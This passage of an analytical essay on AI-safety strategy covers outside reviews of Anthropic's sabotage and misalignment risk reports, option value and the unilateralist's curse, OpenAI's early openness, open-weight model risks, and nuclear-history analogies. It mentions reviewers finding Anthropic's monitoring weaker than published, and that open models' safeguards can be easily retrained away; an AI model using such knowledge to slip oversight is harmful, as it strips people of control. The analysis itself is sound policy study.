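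This last criticism is the most serious, because a reassuring result means little if the method would probably have produced it anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. After reading the report, the reader should put the chance of high risk at:

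(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.16

The report has lowered the figure only from 20% to 16%. With a method that missed a high risk 10% of the time, the figure would fall below 3%.

The public version of Anthropic's report was also more reassuring than the full one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

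One reply is that published and criticized claims are better than none. METR could identify the weak steps in Anthropic's argument only because Anthropic had written it down. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. Anthropic's report also contains admissions that a purely promotional document would leave out. According to a cybersecurity writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

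The reply is convincing if the alternative is silence, but less so when judged by what the public needs, because many people will hear only that an outside group agreed the risk was low. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies that don't make standardized claims anyone could cleanly prove wrong. Anthropic's eight claims are a step toward that standard, but it is hard to say what would falsify a claim that a harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

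In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes unequivocally that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's sabotage risk report counts against the idea that it simply defers to the company. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating each time, including in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also found several of the supporting claims weak.

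A third agreement, in November, shows how much outsiders still have to take on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and publishing the evidence could itself have been a capability externality. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

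The assessment also made it possible to compare what Anthropic said with what it did. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier while Amodei was calling for slower progress. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, so Anthropic didn't break a promise, but his warnings had not yet slowed his own company. The public knows this because Anthropic gave METR access.

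## Why do irreversible and unilateral actions call for more caution?

Irreversible actions call for more caution because people can't correct the mistake once they discover it. A company can rewrite a safety policy, and a funder can decide not to renew a grant. Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill after critics objected. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't get them back from everyone who downloads them. The danger grows if many organizations could take the same step without anyone else's consent, because only one of them has to misjudge it for the harm to occur.

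### Option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it. If a government preserves the land, it can still build there later, but it can't turn a town back into wilderness. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called the option value, which a cost-benefit analysis misses if it ignores what people may learn in the meantime. The option value exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

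Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a tool that finds security flaws in software. The tool has a 60% chance of mostly helping defenders, which would be a gain of 10, and a 40% chance of mostly helping attackers, which would be a loss of 12.

act now = (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) = 1.2

On these figures, publishing is better than never publishing. But suppose that waiting a few months would reveal which outcome to expect, and that the delay would cost 1. The company would then publish only if the news was good:

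wait = (0.6 × 10) − 1 = 5

Waiting is worth about four times as much as acting now. Acting now becomes as good only if delay reduces the value of waiting by 4.8, the expected loss that waiting avoids (a 0.4 chance of losing 12).

If the company learns nothing by waiting, it will face the same gamble later and will also have lost 1 to the delay. Waiting is then worth only 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the company should publish now.

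Most real information is somewhere in between. Suppose the company would get a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whichever outcome is coming, and would publish only if the forecast was favorable:

wait = (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 12) − 1 = 2.84

That is still better than acting now. But if the forecast is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.68, less than acting now, so the company should go ahead. Anyone who wants to wait for more information should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and how reliable it will be.

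The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions that must hold together: irreversibility, uncertainty and an opportunity to learn. The example shows why irreversibility matters. If the company could withdraw the tool quickly enough to limit the loss to 2, acting now would be worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 2) = 5.2, slightly more than waiting.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". AI developers often can't rely on this kind of learning, because they may find out how people misuse a model only after people start using it. A company can learn from real use and keep the option to stop by first giving a small group access through a service it can switch off.

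### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt, and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone. The action happens too often, because only the most optimistic actor has to favor it. The winner's curse is a similar problem in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

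In their model, N actors each estimate the value of an action. Every estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. An actor goes ahead if their own estimate is above zero. If the action is actually harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten actors who each have a 10% chance of being wrong:

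P = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 10% with one actor and 88% with 20, even though nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased toward action. As a group grows, the average of its estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it, and the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken.

An actor may also misjudge a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this started Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak. OpenAI's founders reasoned about Google much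 as Rotblat had about Germany.

### Ways to avoid the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose three approaches. One is for actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may settle the disagreement. But the disagreement is sometimes about whether to share information, as when scientists are deciding whether to reveal how to make a pathogen more contagious.

If the actors can't talk to each other, each can adjust their estimate of the action's benefit. Someone who favors the action should ask what they would believe if they were the only one in favor, since their decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, two actors should each require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54 before acting, and four should each require at least 1.

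People who still disagree can let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, but a majority vote is more accurate. If the ten actors in the earlier example voted and acted only with at least six in favor, the chance of taking the harmful action would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

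Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But scientists who know one another can agree on a pause much more easily than competing companies in several countries.

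### Objections

The 65% figure applies if the actors' mistakes are independent, but safety organizations often share funders and assumptions. If ten laboratories belong to two camps, and everyone within a camp reasons alike, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%. Shared opinions weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make a vote less reliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* described a population in which 90% of people take their views from the same guru. The guru's opinion would win any vote, although it is only one judgment.

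A veto produces the opposite error. If ten actors must all agree to a beneficial action, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues apply their advice to vetoes too, citing the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of which can block a resolution. A rule that lets any worried person stop an AI safety project would prevent harmful projects but also block too many good ones.

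Caution about acting alone can also stop people from speaking out when they are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed their principle of conformity throughout history. They suggest that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also think that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the extra unilateral action caused by the unilateralist's curse happened to offset that deference.

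*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this admission further, arguing that a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress, because loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone. The post recommends arguing about specific harms instead. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but regards well-meaning individuals as a minor part of that problem. Another commenter noted that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, which may not be true of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret. It may not be true of AI companies either, though a company that also wants profit has even more reason to go ahead.

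The most useful reply is Armstrong's (2016) *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, which tries to work out where the curse matters. Armstrong agrees with the theory but points out that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to be worst for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought future AI would fit all three descriptions. This still fits open-weight models fairly well in 2026, because no one can recall a released model if later testing shows it is dangerous.

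### The warnings about OpenAI's openness

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He and Elon Musk thought that if many people had AI, they could keep a few bad actors in check.

Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI. Openness would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that Dr. Amoral doesn't need to mean well.

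Alexander accepted that if AI improved slowly and remained easy to control, openness would help prevent anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only advanced system. But he thought the benefits were too unclear to justify the danger if AI improved suddenly and was hard to control. So far, AI has improved over years and several companies have comparable models, which is closer to the case that favors openness. Control is still an unsolved problem, though, so his concern still applies.

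The warning quickly reached people who could act on it. According to the newsletter Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk a link to the essay on January 2, 2016, and wrote that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis had a commercial reason to discourage a rival that planned to give its work away, but the argument he passed on came from someone without that interest.

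Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever answered the same morning that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

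The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which also shows that the founders had never planned to publish everything. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. His public promise was therefore broader than the private plan. In March 2016, Greg Brockman drafted a more careful answer for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

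Not everyone who worried about AI agreed with Alexander. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the safety community and said many of its members feared concentrating the power to create AGI, a fear she considered justified. Open Philanthropy cited Alexander's essay when it announced its 2017 grant. It said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important. It added that OpenAI's more recent statements were consistent with this view.

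### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom examined the question more systematically in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness might speed up AI, but worried more that it would narrow the gap between competitors, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their data and computing power.

A small lead makes it hard to pause, as Hoffman also argued when he criticized the grant to OpenAI. If a developer needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system is finished, a one-year lead would leave enough time, but a two-month lead wouldn't. By shrinking leads, openness can destroy option value for everyone in the race, including developers who published nothing. A small lead also discourages safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable.

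Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and that openness about an organization's goals could build trust. Outsiders might also contribute more to safety than to capabilities, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about how safe their AI is than about how well it works.

If advanced AI was still far off, whatever a laboratory published in 2017 would probably have spread by the time it became dangerous. A laboratory could then publish early and stop sharing later, as Sutskever had proposed. But Bostrom objected that one of the main reasons for openness is to assure others that nobody will monopolize AI, and a laboratory that can stop sharing at any time gives no such assurance. If it makes a promise to share that it can't easily break, it may have to keep publishing after publishing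 has become dangerous.

OpenAI did become more closed. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk complained that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, and said its mission had never implied giving away AGI.

OpenAI's retreat from openness shows that a laboratory can reverse such a policy with fairly little harm to itself. The company lost some goodwill and was sued, but it kept most of its later discoveries private. It couldn't take back what it had already published, such as its 2020 paper on scaling laws. Alexander's warning was useful even though it came after the launch, because most of the results that OpenAI might have published didn't exist yet.

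### Open-weight models in 2026

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may still keep its training data and methods secret. Users can run the model on their own computers, usually at lower cost, and retrain it for their own purposes.

People who download an open model can also remove its safeguards. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down an account. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can do neither. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a commentary for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that open AI is spreading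 among malicious groups faster than governments are responding.

A developer can withdraw a closed model after releasing it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have done this.

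In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. In a report the next month, Anthropic argued that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors more caution. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs AI and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

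The best closed models are still ahead, but estimates of the gap vary:

| Source | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK government institute, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

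Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British figures. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of only four to six months on public tests. Developers can see the questions on these tests, so some open models may look better on them than they are.

If open models are about four months behind closed ones and open developers keep up their pace, a closed company that paused for six months would fall behind a model that anyone can download. Bostrom worried about this kind of tight race. Keeping a dangerous ability behind a closed service would also give defenders only a few months to prepare before it becomes freely available.

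The case against any single open release is weaker when other developers would soon publish similar models. If one would do so three months later, publishing now is irreversible but brings misuse forward by only three months. When many developers can publish, persuading one to hold back may achieve little, and a rule works only if it covers them all.

Some people see the irreversibility of open weights as an advantage. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight in June, but no company or government can take GLM-5.3 away from someone who has a copy.

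### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting preserves options only if the opportunity lasts, as Musk found when he sued OpenAI too late. If a safety team spends a year perfecting a method, companies may have already trained and released the models it was meant for.

The earlier example can include this. If the company's tool might become useless while it waits, waiting is worth:

(chance that the tool is still useful × 6) − 1

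Waiting is worth the same as acting now, 1.2, when the tool has about a 37% chance of staying useful. If the chance is lower, the company should publish now, even though publishing is irreversible and the company would learn everything it wants to know by waiting.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might save some of those people or help to prevent other catastrophes. Even a modest delay is a serious and permanent loss to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about whether the delay lowers the risk of human extinction. Decisions about delay should therefore account for the harms of too much caution from the start.

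Option value is harder to apply in politics. In his 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky calls it "kind of a bad concept" there. Companies and nonprofits often try to keep their options open when they don't know what to do. But giving a government the option to act is "not a neutral intervention", he says, because nobody knows who will be in power later or whether their goals will resemble those of the people who gave them the option. He has seen people become excited about giving government more power at some times and less at others.

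In Arrow and Fisher's model, whoever preserves the wilderness also decides later what to do with it. An extra option can't hurt them, since they can ignore it. An advocate who helps create a new power over AI hands the later decision to someone else. Suppose a future government has a 60% chance of using the power well, a gain of 10, and a 40% chance of using it badly, a loss of 12. The power is worth 1.2 to the advocate, the same as the original gamble, because the advocate can't stop the government from using it badly.

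Anthropic has supported export controls on advanced chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on Anthropic's own models.

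## Did anyone see the past reversals coming?

People who now blame RLHF or the OpenAI grant for speeding up AI know what happened afterwards. A warning sign has to be useful before the outcome is known, so the fair test is what people could see and what they said at the time.

The table below shows, for each case, whether a sign was visible beforehand, whether anyone publicly warned about it before the outcome, whether they named the mechanism that critics blame today, and how widely people accept that the action did more harm than good. The outcome is the founding of OpenAI for publicity about AGI, and the commercial race that followed ChatGPT for most of the other cases.

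| Case | Sign visible beforehand? | Public warning before the outcome? | Mechanism blamed today? | Accepted as a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity about AGI, before 2015 | Yes: attention | In general terms in 2011; a detailed critique in 2012 | 2011: yes; 2012: no | Disputed, though MIRI's leaders have mixed feelings |
| OpenAI's openness, December 2015 | Yes: irreversibility | Yes, within a week | No: critics feared careless copying more than a commercial race | Rarely, since OpenAI became less open |
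| Grant to OpenAI, March 2017 | Yes: later control | Yes, within weeks | Yes: racing | Disputed |
| RLHF, 2017 | Yes: useful knowledge | Yes, in spring 2022 | Yes: faster commercial products | Disputed, as is the size of any harm |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Yes: useful knowledge | Not about the paper, but about OpenAI's large models, in August 2020 | Partly | Few people judge it separately |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Yes: later control, incentives | Only a general argument from 2017 against adding laboratories | Yes: racing | Disputed |

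The first column is the least informative because every case gets a yes. Anyone who knows the five signs can find at least one in each case, and could probably find one in most other things safety groups have done.

Each warning about a particular decision came after the decision. The delay was less than a week for OpenAI's openness, a few weeks for the grant and about five years for the commercial objection to RLHF.

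OpenAI's early critics also had a different future in mind. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve*, a little-known blog post from December 26, 2015, objected to giving top-tier AI technology to everybody when no one knew where the key breakthroughs would come from. It argued that the first AI to start improving itself could turn a small head start into a permanent lead, but that without such an acceleration, OpenAI had little to worry about in the first place. Scott Alexander was also most worried about sudden progress, and Hoffman wrote that if progress stayed gradual, people might have plenty of time to correct their mistakes. Progress has been fairly gradual so far, and critics now blame OpenAI mainly for a commercial race, which doesn't require a sudden leap.

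### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky, who later arranged the OpenAI grant, wrote the most detailed early warning. In May 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought an AI catastrophe would become more likely if people accepted the institute's arguments.

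The institute wanted to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI with a goal that was good for humanity. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it succeeded, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof, and that somebody then switched the AI on. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the errors.

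Karnofsky thought that an AI designed as what he called a tool would be safer than an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide what to do. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result itself. In his view, the institute assumed that AGI would be an agent and was preparing people to build one, so any effect it had on the risk of extinction would be harmful. But he thought it far more likely that the institute would have no effect.

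Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either right or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky defended the institute by arguing that a tool would need the same safety specialists as an agent, because both have to model the world and understand what the user wants. He added that a tool can also give disastrous advice. In an example from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

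Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for human approval, since factory robots and stock-trading programs act without it. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful than tools, so people have a reason to build them. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be. Karnofsky still thought the institute was promoting the more dangerous approach.

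Hardly anyone blames the institute for that now. Companies released chatbots first and then turned them into agents because customers wanted AI that could do more of the work, which is close to what Muehlhauser expected. Critics instead blame the institute for spreading interest in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding.

Both men nearly identified that mechanism. Karnofsky observed that Peter Thiel, one of the institute's best-known supporters, seemed to want faster innovation in general, which was hard to reconcile with the institute's fear of AGI. He suspected that Thiel might be supporting the institute to increase interest in ambitious technology, but he mentioned this only to show that it lacked impressive endorsements. Yudkowsky listed Demis Hassabis among the AGI developers who didn't consider tools the obvious solution, and noted in passing that Hassabis had several million dollars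 of venture capital. Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to Thiel two years earlier, but neither he nor Karnofsky asked whether that money might be a danger.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of Friendly AI too, and that it would be better to stop them with security measures than to raise awareness. He didn't consider whether the institute might be increasing the number of teams. His warning therefore matches critics' current view of the direction of the institute's influence, but not their view of how it came about.

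In October 2013 Karnofsky questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again, together with Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. At the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asks whether MIRI's work is likely to have a direct impact on getting good outcomes from AI and whether it is trying to reach the right people. Both questions are about usefulness. Four years later he made the grant to OpenAI, where Amodei was working, and in 2021 Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Both men appear in the table even though they had a habit of criticizing other people's safety strategies.

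### Why people hesitated to criticize OpenAI

In August 2020, soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a LessWrong contributor asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Friends had been asking, but the contributor had found only a three-year-old post on the subject. The contributor first asked whether OpenAI was increasing the risk, then reworded the question after another user suggested making clear that OpenAI meant well.

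The answers were mixed, sometimes within a single reply. One participant thought OpenAI would probably do more harm than good because it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, but praised its caution in releasing models and its limit on investors' profits. Another argued that building very large models early would prevent surprises later, since nobody could then make a sudden leap just by spending more. The questioner pointed out that this would work only if the gains from making models larger became small before the models reached AGI.

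They also argued about whether other companies would have built equally large models anyway. One participant expected them to do so within a few years, because larger models worked better and would make money. Another answered that many companies could have afforded to train 2012's successful image-recognition networks years earlier, but nobody had believed in the approach enough to try it. Christiano and Habryka had much the same argument about RLHF more than two years later.

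Some of the reassurance looks weaker now. According to one reply, OpenAI was reducing the risk of misuse because a company with capped profits was less likely to abuse its power if it developed transformative AI first. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

A former MIRI employee gave the fullest answer, explaining why the question was hard to discuss in public. Someone who wants OpenAI to change may choose the most persuasive argument over the most informative one, and the people who know most are close to OpenAI and have reasons to be careful. It would be easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were lowering the risk but very difficult to name three who were raising it, because of the social consequences and the possible danger to the people named. The former employee also thought it made more sense to judge particular policies than the organization as a whole.

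The concern about personal safety had some background. In the discussion of Hoffman's 2017 essay, an anonymous programmer reported death threats from people who feared AGI, including one made in person at a meetup. Another participant asked for names and evidence, but the programmer refused, to avoid attracting more attention.

Some people worried that the debate could itself do harm. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2021, one participant thought that the forum's users could handle the subject, but that the conversation would go so badly in some communities that it would be better not to have it.

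More people therefore probably had doubts than the public record shows. Hoffman wrote in 2017 that he had talked with many people worried about AI risk and hadn't found one who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. But these were people he happened to know, and those who saw no problem with OpenAI had little reason to write about it.

After Amodei, Chris Olah and others left OpenAI, someone returned to the 2020 discussion to ask whether the departures had changed anyone's mind. One participant was now more worried about OpenAI. Their exchange was about OpenAI, not the laboratory the group might start.

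### The Einstein-Szilard letter

The best-known case outside AI began on August 2, 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he and the physicist Leo Szilard had prepared. They told Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction now seemed achievable and might lead to extremely powerful bombs, one of which could destroy a whole port if carried there by boat. They added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments.

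Einstein and Szilard wanted to protect people from Hitler, who they feared would get the bomb first. But their letter, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces in full, contains most of the warning signs. They drew a powerful government's attention to a new weapon, and nobody could take back the knowledge that such a bomb was possible. They asked the government to find money to speed up the experiments. They also hoped to keep some influence through a trusted person who would link the government and the physicists.

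The remaining sign, incentive drift, appeared later. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project for fear of a German bomb, then asked to leave, but few of his colleagues did the same. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that in 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

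The hope of controlling the bomb later also failed. Roosevelt put nuclear policy in the hands of a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on clear terms before using the bomb, and to consider whether using it would start an arms race. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. According to Ord, its main result was that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, fired many of the signers.

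*Linkpost*, a review of a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on these failures, considers two possible lessons. The stronger is that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. The reviewer isn't fully convinced of that but accepts a weaker version, that anyone who wants influence has to understand the institutions involved. Szilard never had a vote, but Open Philanthropy did have one through its seat on OpenAI's board.

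In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project* (1952), Einstein wrote that he had been well aware of the "dreadful danger for all mankind" if the experiments succeeded, but had seen no other way out. In *Letter to Stalin* (1947), Szilard wrote that the deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union did not surprise most of the people who had worked on atomic energy during the war. Both men were looking back after Hiroshima, so Bohr's proposal and Szilard's petition, which date from before the arms race, are better evidence of what scientists foresaw. As with RLHF, the warnings came before the outcome but years after the decision that led to it.

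Einstein came to regret the letter. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would "never have lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, as *Time* recounts. In 1954 he told an old friend that signing it was the "one great mistake" of his life, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb*.

The 1947 remark depends on a fact that Einstein could not have known in 1939. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) treats the letter as a cautionary tale about well-meaning people who race an opponent who isn't racing. It pairs the atomic bomb with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) adds that racing is sometimes justified, and that even a mistaken race isn't always dangerous. Ord thinks that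 racing Germany was reasonable, since it had the industrial capacity to build a bomb. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. He also notes that, predictably, signs of American work slightly accelerated the German program.

It is also unclear how much the letter changed. Ord describes the committee Roosevelt set up as badly run and short of resources. The United States spent more than 100 times as much on the effort in its last three years as in its first three. The large program started after a British committee concluded that a bomb was practical and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over to ask why the Americans were ignoring its report. The British work began with a memorandum by two refugees from Germany and didn't depend on Einstein. The letter may have been no more decisive than Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel.

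Szilard has also been cited as a success, someone who predicted a dangerous technology years in advance and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study by Katja Grace, who set out to check whether that story was true. Szilard's life can illustrate foresight if the account starts with his secrecy, or a backfire if it starts with his letter to Roosevelt.

### Warnings that did not come true

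Szilard spent much of 1939 and 1940 urging physicists not to publish. He persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. This probably pushed the Germans toward heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. But Soviet scientists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Ord also cites the American physicist Edwin McMillan, who gave away a major atomic secret by publishing his discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium. The effects were smaller than people had feared.

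In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues immediately did the calculations and found that it couldn't happen. Teller's warning was wrong, but it was worth making because checking it took little work and the disaster could have ended life on Earth. But even expert calculations can be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not add to the explosion.

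False alarms about AI are harder to identify because critics can say the harm is still to come. Hoffman expected the OpenAI grant to make it harder for long-term safety organizations to raise money. Funding for AI safety grew instead, much of it from Open Philanthropy, although nobody knows how much it would have grown without the grant.

Some work that people flagged as risky is now widely valued. The 2021 study of helpful, honest and harmless language models came with such a warning, and its three aims are now common terms in the field. Participants in the 2020 discussion who worried about OpenAI were grateful that it supported Olah, whose interpretability research many safety researchers admire. In biology, the recombinant DNA techniques that worried scientists enough to pause their work in 1974 now produce most of the world's insulin.

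### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

The table's six cases are so closely connected that they count as closer to one case than to six. Four of them happened at OpenAI. The other two are Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, and publicity about AGI, which matters largely because it may have helped to create OpenAI and its rival DeepMind. The same few people also recur across the cases, including Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. If OpenAI turns out to have been good for safety overall, the assessment of most of these cases would change.

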